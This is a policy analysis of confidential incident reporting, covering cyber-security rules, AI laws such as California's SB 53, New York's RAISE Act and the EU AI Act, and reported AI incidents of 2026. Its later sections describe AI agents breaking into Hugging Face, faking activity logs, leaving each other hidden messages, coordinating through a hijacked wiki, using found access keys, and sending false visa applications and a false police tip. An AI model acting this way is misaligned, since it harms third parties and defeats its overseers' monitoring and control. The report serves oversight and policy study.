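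The final law reduces this danger in two ways. First, companies have to report only flaws that somebody is already exploiting, so every flaw on the list is known to at least one attacker. Second, the national team that first receives a report can delay passing it on in exceptional cases, such as when a flaw would become much more dangerous if more people knew about it. If the manufacturer claims that such an exception applies, ENISA at first learns only that a report exists, which product it concerns and roughly how the attack works.

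A delay means other countries hear later. If the Dutch team held back its report on the door locks for a week, locks in the other 11 countries would stay exposed for that week unless the company warned its customers directly.

China's rule covers far more flaws. Since September 2021, companies that provide network products in China have had to report flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them, whether or not anyone has exploited them. The rule also restricts passing details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. The ministry therefore learns of flaws before the manufacturer has had time to fix them, and possibly before any attacker knows about them.

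Researchers outside China have argued that these reports reach its intelligence services. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* for 2022 found that hackers linked to the Chinese state had increased their use of previously unknown flaws, and called this a likely result of the rule. That evidence rests mostly on timing, and hackers can also find or buy flaws themselves. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso's *Sleight of Hand* (2023), written for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traced how the ministry shares the reports with other bodies. It concluded that the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, has access to them.

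This is better evidence of access to the reports than of their use in attacks, because it does not trace a particular flaw from a company's filing to an attack. China's government denies sponsoring such attacks, and the rule forbids anyone to use flaws to endanger network security. But a company has to decide whether to file before the dispute is settled. If it believes that the agency might use the report against the company's customers, a promise to keep the report from the public will not reassure it.

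### Duplicate reports and thin ones

One attack can set off several reporting duties. If a software company loses customers' personal data in an attack that also compromises its product, it may have to report under the Cyber Resilience Act, NIS2 and EU data-protection law. American companies also complain of overlapping duties. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026), CISA's proposal would cover 72,000 defence contractors that already report cyber incidents to the Pentagon. Listed companies must also file a disclosure with the SEC within four days of deciding that an incident is material, according to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*. That disclosure is public, so the attack may not stay secret for long even if the report to CISA is confidential.

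The usual remedy for duplicate reporting is to let companies file once. ENISA's platform does this across borders, so the Dutch company files one report instead of 12, but it covers only reports under the Cyber Resilience Act. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point for reports under several EU laws. The US act excuses a company from reporting to CISA if it has made a similar report to another federal agency that has an agreement to share it with CISA.

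Filing one report to satisfy several laws has drawbacks. A shared portal holds more material for an intruder to steal. In the United States, a regulator that accepts reports to CISA in place of reports to itself is no longer bound by the act's use limit, so a company that avoids a second filing this way may lose its protection against that regulator.

The other common complaint is that a report written after one day contains too little to be useful. Jones says the engineers who draft it are often the ones trying to fix the flaw, so paperwork delays the fix. But the early warning doesn't have to explain the attack, and it requires so little information that somebody else could probably write it. Reports with little detail, like hedge funds' loss notices, are also more useful when several arrive at once. If three makers of building controls send early warnings on the same day, a response team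 has good reason to telephone all three, even if none of them yet knows the cause.

Early deadlines will also produce false alarms, especially when lawyers advise companies to report if in doubt, as *CRA Reporting Obligations* does. The later reporting stages help to identify them. If the Dutch company discovers on Thursday that a former employee had been opening the doors with an old password, it can ask the response team to close the report, and the false alarm has taken a short form and two days of attention. By contrast, a bank that files a suspicious activity report usually hears nothing more about it, and FinCEN may never learn whether the suspicion was right. A response team that keeps the reports from every stage can compare each early warning with what the company eventually found, and learn which early signs deserve a telephone call.

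## What AI laws require developers to report in confidence

A cyber-security report normally describes an attack on a firm's product or network, but a report about advanced AI may have to describe something the firm's own product did or may soon be able to do. Lawmakers have found it easier to write rules for the first kind of report, so by December 2026 most reporting duties on AI developers concerned incidents. California and the European Union also required some information about risks that had not yet caused harm, but let developers decide most of what to measure.

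### The first federal duty, 2023 to 2025

The first compulsory American scheme required companies to report unusually early. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry. Companies that were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations had to tell the Commerce Department about the work, how they protected the model from theft, and how it had performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do something dangerous.

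In September 2024 the department proposed to turn this into a periodic filing. It had already run a pilot survey, according to Durán in *US targets AI risks with mandatory reporting*. Each quarter, a company would have reported any such training that it had started or planned to start within six months, so the government could have learned about a model before it existed. The department would then have sent the company questions to answer within 30 days. The Defense Production Act also protects confidential answers, and an official who wilfully discloses one can go to prison for up to a year.

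President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalized the proposal. As a result, nobody knows whether quarterly reports would have given useful warning, or whether the department had the staff to read them.

### California's two filings

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million are "large" and have extra duties. Developers file their reports with the California Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes.

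*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the thinking behind SB 53. Policymakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave the public exposed. The act is meant to produce evidence in the meantime. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check their claims.

The first filing is an event notice. A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

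- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

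A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The first three kinds of event all require actual harm, so only the fourth can give an early warning.

Suppose an AI agent at a large developer uses a stolen password to run its own jobs on another company's servers. Nobody is hurt, and cleaning up costs $200,000. The developer discovers this on 1 March 2027. If the agent left an accurate log of its actions, none of the four definitions seems to apply, so the developer would not have to report the incident to California. If the agent falsified the log to get past the developer's monitoring, the fourth definition may apply, and a report would then be due by 16 March. But the developer first has to decide that the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and it has obvious reasons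 to decide that it doesn't.

The second filing is closer to the reports that banks and fund managers send their regulators. Every three months, a large developer must send the Office a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. This covers the period before release, when outsiders know least. Chan and colleagues complained that existing frameworks either miss internal use or fail to specify indicators. California's framework covers internal use but doesn't specify indicators, so a developer could report the share of research its AI systems do with little supervision, or it could offer only general reassurances.

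The developer can also set its own "reasonable" schedule instead of reporting every three months. Because the duty is to summarise assessments, a developer that assesses less has less to send. The act limits this by requiring large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers how they assess internal use. Still, the Office has no threshold like the broker's 120 percent for judging when a summary should cause concern.

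### Secrecy and penalties in California

Both filings are exempt from California's public-records law, and the Office must restrict the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know. A developer does not have to argue that a filing contains trade secrets. Congress gave Form PF similar protection.

The incident reports can be shared more widely than the summaries. The Office or the state's attorney general may send them to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. California's exemption does not bind federal agencies, so the developer would probably have to rely on Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act to keep the federal copy confidential.

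From 1 January 2027 the Office must also publish an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, with the information combined and the names removed. That should let the public see whether the scheme is working without exposing particular filings. But anonymity will be hard to achieve, because only a handful of companies train models this large and a description of an incident may identify one of them even without a name. If the Office responds by publishing only a total, readers will learn little about the incidents beyond their number.

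A large developer that fails to report an incident can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company in that class. If the state discovers one concealed incident in ten, the average penalty for concealing an incident is at most $100,000, which is unlikely to outweigh the fear of bad publicity. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must also report incidents, but it faces no fine under the act if it doesn't.

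SB 53 puts no limit on using a report as evidence against the company that filed it. The act forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with a narrow exception for statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time.

Employees may do more than fines to make developers report honestly. The act protects staff who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, and large developers must give them an anonymous channel inside the company. Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office. California may therefore learn about an incident from an employee as well as from the developer, while NHTSA lacked this kind of second source.

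Ziosi and co-authors call the act a "critical first step" and say that California still has to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They identify how to sort incident reports as one of the early decisions that will shape the scheme. Several of them have since moved to organisations with a stake in these decisions, including one to the Office of Emergency Services and one to Anthropic.

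### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its incident duty resembles California's but gives developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days. In the earlier example, if the falsified log made the event reportable, the report would be due in New York by Thursday 4 March, twelve days before California's deadline. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

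Who receives the reports may matter more than the deadline. They will go to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department already receives confidential filings from these firms and requires them to report cyber-security incidents within 72 hours. Its staff may not understand AI agents, but they know how to handle late or evasive notices.

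A developer covered by both laws will probably investigate at New York's pace and send California much the same document. California's 15-day deadline would then mainly help companies that New York does not cover. Ziosi and co-authors write that Illinois has also modelled its framework, SB 315, on SB 53.

SB 53 also lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's. Developers can then comply with that instead, which would spare them duplicate reports. But a federal scheme that covers only incidents would not replace the summaries of internal use, which are a separate duty.

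### Model reports and incident reports in the EU

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

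The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail on the act's requirements. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the act. Meta declined to sign when the Code came out. Companies that have not signed must show compliance by other means, so the exact deadlines below bind only signatories.

| What the model was involved in | First report due |
|---|---|
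| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cyber-security breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. Developers have longer to report a death than a breach. A breach can spread while the developer is writing the report, whereas it may take some time to establish whether a model contributed to a death. The developer sends an update at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. This staging follows the same logic as Europe's cyber-security rules. In the example, if the agent's model was on the EU market and the break-in was serious enough, the AI Office would expect a first report by Saturday 6 March.

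The Code's other main filing is the model report, which a developer normally gives the AI Office by the time it releases the model. The report sets out the results of the developer's evaluations and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. If the developer later has reason to think this explanation no longer holds, it must update the report. For its most capable models, it must update the report at least every six months regardless.

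These updates are the closest equivalent in AI law to a broker's capital notice. A signatory defines levels of risk, mostly by what a model can do, and includes a safety margin. For example, it might decide that a model able to complete 50 percent of a set of cyber-attack tasks would be too dangerous to release without new safeguards, and set the warning level at 40 percent. This ten-point margin serves the same purpose as the broker's 20 percent margin. But the SEC set one margin for all brokers, while each AI developer chooses its own test, limit and margin. The AI Office may therefore receive a reassuring figure from one company and an alarming one from another for equally dangerous models.

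Signatories must also estimate when their models will reach the next level of risk. An honest estimate could be more useful than the evaluation results, because it might give the AI Office months to prepare. It would also be commercially sensitive, since a competitor could use it to infer the developer's research schedule.

The act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, but unlike California's law, it has no blanket exemption for AI filings. Under the EU's general law on access to documents, anyone may ask the Commission for a report. The Commission can refuse to protect a company's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest favors disclosure. A journalist would have a serious argument for disclosure if the report concerned a danger to life.

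Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, so even a one-in-ten chance of discovery makes the expected fine for concealment €60 million at that maximum. The European penalties should therefore influence a large developer much more than California's.

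The EU scheme's duties depend largely on a model reaching the market. This is a drawback because a developer that keeps its best model for its own researchers may have to report little to the AI Office beyond the first notification. California would require the same developer to submit a summary every three months.

### The White House's demand for immediate disclosure

In December 2026 the US government had no compulsory reporting scheme of its own for AI developers, although some of its statements in October suggested otherwise. President Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October, after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into systems without being instructed to. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's official term for AI of any level of ability.) According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer,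 2026), the task force said within days that developers "must immediately disclose" incidents and act quickly to repair any harm. Its leaders added that they would not tolerate "delayed notification".

They did not say what would happen to a company that delayed. The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force gave Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, the job of building a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its restrictions). So when the task force demanded immediate disclosure, it had not yet settled how companies should report or exactly what they had to include.

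A developer trying to comply would have had to guess which incidents to report. It might have telephoned an official about a dramatic break-in but not about an agent that nearly escaped. An unwilling developer could have argued that it had broken no rule. The demand probably still had some effect, because the government is a large customer and can cause a company trouble in other ways, but such pressure works best on incidents that are likely to become public anyway.

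Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs the task force, said on 17 October that it was considering compulsory reporting. MeriTalk quotes him as saying that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat" and that its exchanges with companies must be "candid and comprehensive". These aims are compatible, but the first makes the second harder, because people are not usually candid with authorities who may charge them. The task force's recommendations are due in February 2027.

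### Control incidents and near misses

The most useful federal document so far is voluntary. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten practices for organisations that train or test AI agents, and supplies definitions that the October demand lacked. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, and the cyber-security agency CISA published it on 16 October.

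A control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise limits set by the operator. The limits can be explicit, such as a blocked website, or implicit in the task. An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

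Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a fault in a test copy of a payroll system. The agent finds a password for the real system and logs in. That is a control incident if the action is significant, even if the agent changes nothing and nobody outside the company is affected. If the agent logged in because it read a web page where a hacker had hidden an instruction to do so, it would not be a control incident under the definition, because an adversary gave the instruction. It could still be a cyber-security incident, to which other rules apply.

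Suppose the agent tries the password and finds that it expired the day before. This looks like a near miss, because only luck kept the agent out, but the attempt itself could also count as an incident, because the agent had already gone beyond its task. The agencies expect organisations to write their own criteria and severity scores, and list a common scoring system as future work. Until one exists, two companies could count the same event differently, as carmakers did when they filed the same fault under different codes.

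The definitions still cover much more than those in California's SB 53, which would require developers to report the payroll events only if the agent had deceived its developer or somebody had been hurt. These events are also far more common than catastrophes, so an agency could learn something from their number and type before anything terrible happened.

As National Law Review describes the reporting practices, an organisation should first tell anyone whose systems an AI agent compromised and file all reports the law already requires. It may then share incidents and near misses with NIST's and NSA's centres for AI security. This voluntary report should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, because a normal cyber-security report would record only which system the agent had entered.

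Companies have reason to hesitate, because someone who later sues might demand the material they keep under the practices. This material is the model's weights, logs and recorded reasoning, as far as an investigation needs them. The document does not address legal privilege, so National Law Review suggests that lawyers direct investigations where appropriate. The publication also expects courts and insurers to treat the practices as a benchmark for reasonable behaviour. If they do, ignoring the practices could hurt a company in court or with its insurers, even though no agency can fine it. That would encourage companies to keep better records, but not necessarily to send near misses to the government.

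Such reports have no confidentiality protection of their own. A developer would again depend on Exemption 4, and would weaken its claim if it followed the document's advice to share information publicly.

### The November advice on liability

The Shorouk News article *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays Bloomberg's account in Arabic, says task force officials advised federal agencies on 12 November to limit liability for cyber-security incidents for the next 12 months, and possibly longer. It says the aim was to get AI companies to report serious incidents. An unnamed official told Bloomberg that the standards agencies use when they take action after such incidents might be out of date and might discourage companies from sharing important information.

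This was a marked change from a month earlier, when, according to Eastland (2026) in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, the administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety.

Other accounts disagree about who would benefit. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed. Similarly, the Reuters story published by CNA as *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* refers to critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, that fear legal consequences if they come forward. That story covers Michael's work on reporting standards for AI developers as a separate item.

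Two of the three accounts therefore point to the victims of attacks. If an AI agent broke into a bank, the bank could expect some leniency from its regulator, while the agent's developer might get none. That would not make developers more willing to report, but a bank that feels safe reporting an intrusion could help the government discover an incident that the developer has hidden.

Even if the advice covers developers, it is weaker than a safe harbour in a statute. Agencies can restrain only themselves, so customers and state attorneys general could still sue. The usual time limit for federal civil penalties is five years, so an agency that chose not to seek penalties in 2027 could still do so in 2029 unless it had made a binding promise. Andrew Ferguson, one of the task force's leaders, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission. According to Shorouk News, the commission laid the groundwork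 for legal action against AI companies within days of the White House accord. A developer's lawyers would want to know whether a report to the task force could reach the commission.

Another protection was in doubt at the same time, as CNA reported that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was due to expire in December. Companies and the government rely on this law for much of their information sharing about digital threats.

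### The accord and early access to models

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the White House accord, which the heads of six companies signed in late September, is voluntary. According to the Czech news site iDNES.cz, the companies' promises include internal controls to track what their models can do, dedicated internal teams, independent outside auditors and an independent committee to oversee the teams.

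On 3 December the administration and the six companies set dates for some of these steps. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for its controls in place by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the same January date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

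None of these milestones involves sending a report to an agency, though they could improve a later reporting scheme. An auditor who has watched a developer's models for a year could say whether its figures are accurate, which NHTSA could not do for carmakers' counts. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, and an auditor who found an alarming trend would have no duty under the accord to tell the government.

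The government can also measure some risks itself. An executive order of June 2026 provides for agencies to test advanced models up to 30 days before public release and for the results to be kept confidential, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs AI Cybersecurity Order After Debate Over Its Reach* (2026). The government needs the developer's consent to run these tests, but it does not have to rely on the developer to report its own results honestly. The tests also come late, because a developer may have been using a model internally for months by the time it is 30 days from release.

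### A bill in Congress and a review in Australia

Congressman Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers to report capabilities as well as incidents. According to his press release, reprinted in the Gladewater Mirror, the Commerce Department would designate the models capable enough to pose significant risks. Their developers would have seven days to report dangerous activity, such as a model's attempt to resist shutdown or the theft of its weights. They would also have to report evidence that a model can autonomously speed up the development of more powerful AI.

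This last item would bring AI R&D automation into a federal event notice. It would also be the hardest to enforce, because evidence of a capability builds up over time, while the theft of a model's weights happens on a particular day. If a model does 10 percent of a developer's research in January, 20 percent in March and 35 percent in June, it is unclear when the seven days begin. Commerce would need to set a numerical threshold, as the SEC did, and the bill directs it to consult developers, researchers and security officials on thresholds.

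Commerce would have to notify congressional leaders and committee chairs of the most serious matters within 48 hours. That would make it harder for an agency to receive a warning and forget it, as NHTSA did. A report could also reach politicians before anyone had checked it. The bill has protections for sensitive information, but they could not stop a member of Congress from revealing a report in debate.

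Australia has so far only agreed to consider making companies notify the authorities of AI incidents within fixed periods. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays The Guardian, reports that the government accepted this and the other 17 recommendations of a review that followed an OpenAI agent's access to official data. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also promised a new AI safety regulator.

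A government can accept a recommendation to consider a duty without creating one. Another recommendation may also make developers less candid. Under it, officials would consider a criminal offence for developers whose models cause harm after they failed to take reasonable precautions. A company that might face prosecution has more reason to investigate before reporting, and to let its lawyers edit the report. Australia could reduce this problem by limiting how reports can be used, as the US cyber-incident act does.

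### Which duties cover indicators

The table covers the federal practices and the rules that differ most in their terms, among those in force or due to take effect in January 2027. The entry "Mostly incidents" means that a model's deception can trigger a report before anyone is harmed.

| Filing | Who files | When | To whom | Protection | Maximum penalty | Indicators or incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
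| California, internal-use summaries | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from public-records law | $1 million per violation | Indicators, if the developer chooses to include them |
| California, critical safety incidents | Frontier developers | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | The same Office; a suitable authority for urgent cases | Exempt from public-records law | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | Mostly incidents |
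| New York, critical safety incidents | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | State records law exempts trade secrets | $1 million, then $3 million | Mostly incidents |
| EU, model reports | Signatories with systemic-risk models | By release, then updates | AI Office | Officials must protect trade secrets | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Indicators, chosen by the developer |
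| EU, serious incidents | Providers of systemic-risk models | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office | Officials must protect trade secrets | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Incidents |
| US voluntary practices | Organisations training or testing agents | After any reports the law requires | NIST and NSA | General exemptions only | None | Incidents and near misses |

An agency that receives only incident reports can count incidents, but it can't tell whether a year with few of them means that models have become safer or that developers have used them less. Suppose one company reports four control incidents in a million hours of agents' work, and another reports two in 100,000 hours. The second company has half as many incidents but five times the rate. None of the incident duties in the table expressly requires a developer to report how many hours its agents worked.

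## What the AI incidents of 2026 showed about reporting

Nobody outside the companies can work out such a rate for the AI incidents of 2026, but the known dates of several incidents show how long a developer took to notice what its model had done and then to tell anyone.

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cyber-security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Earlier in the year, OpenAI agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages to each other. Models that Anthropic was testing sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department and an invented tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police.

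| Case | Happened | Developer noticed | Authority told | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | EU told, date not public | 16 July (the attack); 21 July (OpenAI's role) |
| German wiki | Spring, for two months | Weeks before 5 September | EU told by mid-September, exact date not public | 4 September |
| Visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October |
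| Police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |

The Hugging Face dates come mostly from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August. The main accounts of the wiki incident are SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Anthropic dates come from PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*.

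PJ Media dates the 19 visa applications to August 2025, but Hoefer says all 20 were made "across May and August", apparently of 2026. The table uses Hoefer's dates. If PJ Media is right, Anthropic took more than a year, rather than several weeks, to notice most of the applications.

### How the cases became public

Hugging Face itself detected the break-in to its systems. Outside researchers exposed the wiki takeover by rebuilding deleted pages from the site's edit history. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI has acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into the software package repository RubyGems, only after third parties made them public. Anthropic found the visa applications and the police tip by searching its own records.

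An incident was therefore more likely to become public if it left traces on somebody else's website, or if the developer was looking for it. The cases can't show how often agents misbehave, or whether a company with no known incidents has safer models or just searches less.

The 2026 incidents also can't show how well confidential reporting works, because the number of confidential filings is unknown. California may have received many useful summaries of risks from internal use. Cal OES, the office that receives them, repeats the legal duty to file on its web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. But Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing on 10 August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The public probably knew no more than she did.

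### Late detection and late reporting

Anthropic found the false police tip 72 days after its model sent it, and told the police nine days later. The police criticised both delays, but most of that time passed before Anthropic knew there was anything to report.

A stricter deadline would have made little difference. If New York's 72-hour rule had been in force and had covered the tip, Anthropic would have had to report it by 1 October, and the police would have heard after 75 days instead of 81. A 24-hour deadline would have saved another two days. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 13 October, so Anthropic would have met it with six days to spare.

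Anthropic has a reasonable explanation for noticing so late. In July it began reviewing transcripts of its models' work, starting with cyber-security tests that were supposed to have no internet access. It then searched other tests, first for incidents as serious as the break-ins it had disclosed that summer, and then for milder ones. A company with a huge number of transcripts should look for the worst cases first. Anthropic also says these incidents had "minimal real-world impact", and the known facts support this. The State Department processed none of the applications, and a spam filter caught the tip before detectives saw it.

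Still, the filter belonged to the police, and Anthropic could not have counted on it. If the tip had reached a detective in July, the detective could have wasted weeks on it before Anthropic found it, too late for a quick report to prevent the harm.

OpenAI's records also show long delays at the other stage. On 16 September it published reports on six more cases in which its models had misbehaved. The table compares three of these with the two earlier cases that have exact dates. The dates for the three new cases come from Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* and The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

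| Event | From event to detection | From detection to first known notice outside the company |
|---|---|---|
| False police tip (Anthropic) | 72 days | 9 days |
| Hugging Face breach (OpenAI) | 7 days | 1 day |
| Unauthorised instructions in a model's own notes (OpenAI) | 22 days | 38 days |
| Use of an access key found online (OpenAI) | 10 days | 114 days |
| File uploaded to the public internet (OpenAI) | About 7 months | 114 days |

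A 15-day deadline would have cut each of the two longest reporting delays by 99 days, but it would not have shortened the seven months before OpenAI discovered the upload. A regulator that looked only at the total delay would not know whether to demand faster reporting or better monitoring. Five events are too few to rank the companies, and OpenAI may have told an agency about some of them in confidence.

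A deadline that runs from discovery can reward a developer for monitoring badly. Anthropic had to explain 20 visa applications to the White House because it searched its transcripts, whereas a developer that never searched would have had nothing to explain. Members of Congress asked about Anthropic's monitoring in a follow-up letter about the earlier break-ins, published by the Office of Rep. Casar. They asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular, a security firm involved in the tests, had noticed unusual activity before 23 July, and who was responsible for reviewing the network logs. According to the letter, Anthropic's first reply had not answered the first of these questions.

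It can also be hard to say when a developer has detected something. The table counts OpenAI as having detected the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, when OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. (Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, writes that OpenAI knew nothing until Hugging Face told it several weeks later, but this conflicts with the timeline, since OpenAI announced its role just eight days after the attack ended.) But the San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, two months before the breach. The report was very late if that activity started the reporting period. Otherwise, the law gave OpenAI no reason to report the sign that would have been most useful.

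### Which duties applied

No compulsory duty clearly applied to any of the four main cases, although an authority eventually heard about each of them.

OpenAI has called the Hugging Face breach its most severe incident of this kind. But Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The legal think tank LawAI also thought the breach did not fit three of the law's four kinds of incident, and doubted that it fit the fourth, a model's deception of its developer.

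The agents had left each other hidden messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which was certainly deception. The law makes an exception for tests designed to provoke deception, but this test was meant to measure hacking skill. It is less clear whether the episode showed a materially greater risk of a catastrophe on the scale the law covers. Several hundred agents attacking a company together is alarming, but they obtained only limited private data. The Office's spokesperson said that the law was never meant to make every cyber-security incident at an AI company reportable, which is a fair description of the text legislators passed.

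The duty to report under EU law was doubtful for a different reason. Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the EU AI Act exempts testing before release and ties the duty to report incidents to market access. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was a research model it had never released. It notified the EU authorities anyway, so it may have told them more than the law required.

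The wiki takeover did not fit the European rules well either. The Code of Practice sets deadlines for reporting serious cyber-security breaches and serious harm. As The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes, a wiki full of agents' messages does not clearly count as either. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has shown that they did measurable harm.

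OpenAI eventually filed a report about the wiki with the European Commission. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this but would not say when the report arrived. The act requires reports "without undue delay", and without the date the public cannot judge whether OpenAI complied. The Commission could have released the date without revealing anything about OpenAI's technology.

Anthropic's two cases fell even further below the thresholds. The models had not deceived Anthropic or injured anyone, so California's definitions did not cover the cases, and New York's law was not yet in force. The White House demanded immediate disclosure on 9 October, but Anthropic had already notified the police and the State Department. The federal definition of a control incident came a week later, and only in voluntary guidance. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look like a control incident, because the model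 was supposed to fill in a practice form and went to the real website instead.

OpenAI has since asked California to widen its law to cover conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and expose that party's confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The change would cover the Hugging Face breach, and the word "could" might bring in some near misses. But it would probably miss the other three main cases, because anyone could fill in the visa form or the police form, and there is no sign that the wiki held anything confidential.

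An early-warning scheme that left out the wiki incident would have a serious gap. For two months, OpenAI's agents used the wiki, an outside website, to send each other messages, posting 17,000 or 18,000 times. In July, about 1,200 agents found an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. An agency that had heard about the wiki in May could have asked how the agents were reaching the internet and whether they were coordinating elsewhere.

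This argument benefits from hindsight. OpenAI says it did not disclose the wiki activity because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported. An official who read about odd posts on an abandoned website might have agreed. NHTSA's staff did nothing even when they had a police report that named the faulty ignition switch. But an agency can't connect an event in May with one in July if it receives no report of the first.

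### OpenAI's framework for reporting misalignment

OpenAI responded to the criticism over the wiki by writing its own reporting rules. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September with the six case reports, sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose such events. It uses "misalignment" for behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. This covers much more than the state laws do, because an event can qualify without anyone being hurt.

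Any employee can flag a suspected case. Safety and alignment staff then decide what happened, whether it affected anyone outside the company, and whether to publish it. They put each case on one of three tracks, which Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes:

- cases ready for disclosure, which OpenAI aims to publish within six business days
- cases that need a minor investigation, which it aims to publish within 12 business days
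- larger investigations, which have no fixed timetable

If the 12 days had run from discovery, OpenAI would have published the access key case around 10 June instead of 16 September. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, the company admits that its earlier disclosures were "ad hoc" and that it often waited to combine several cases in one report.

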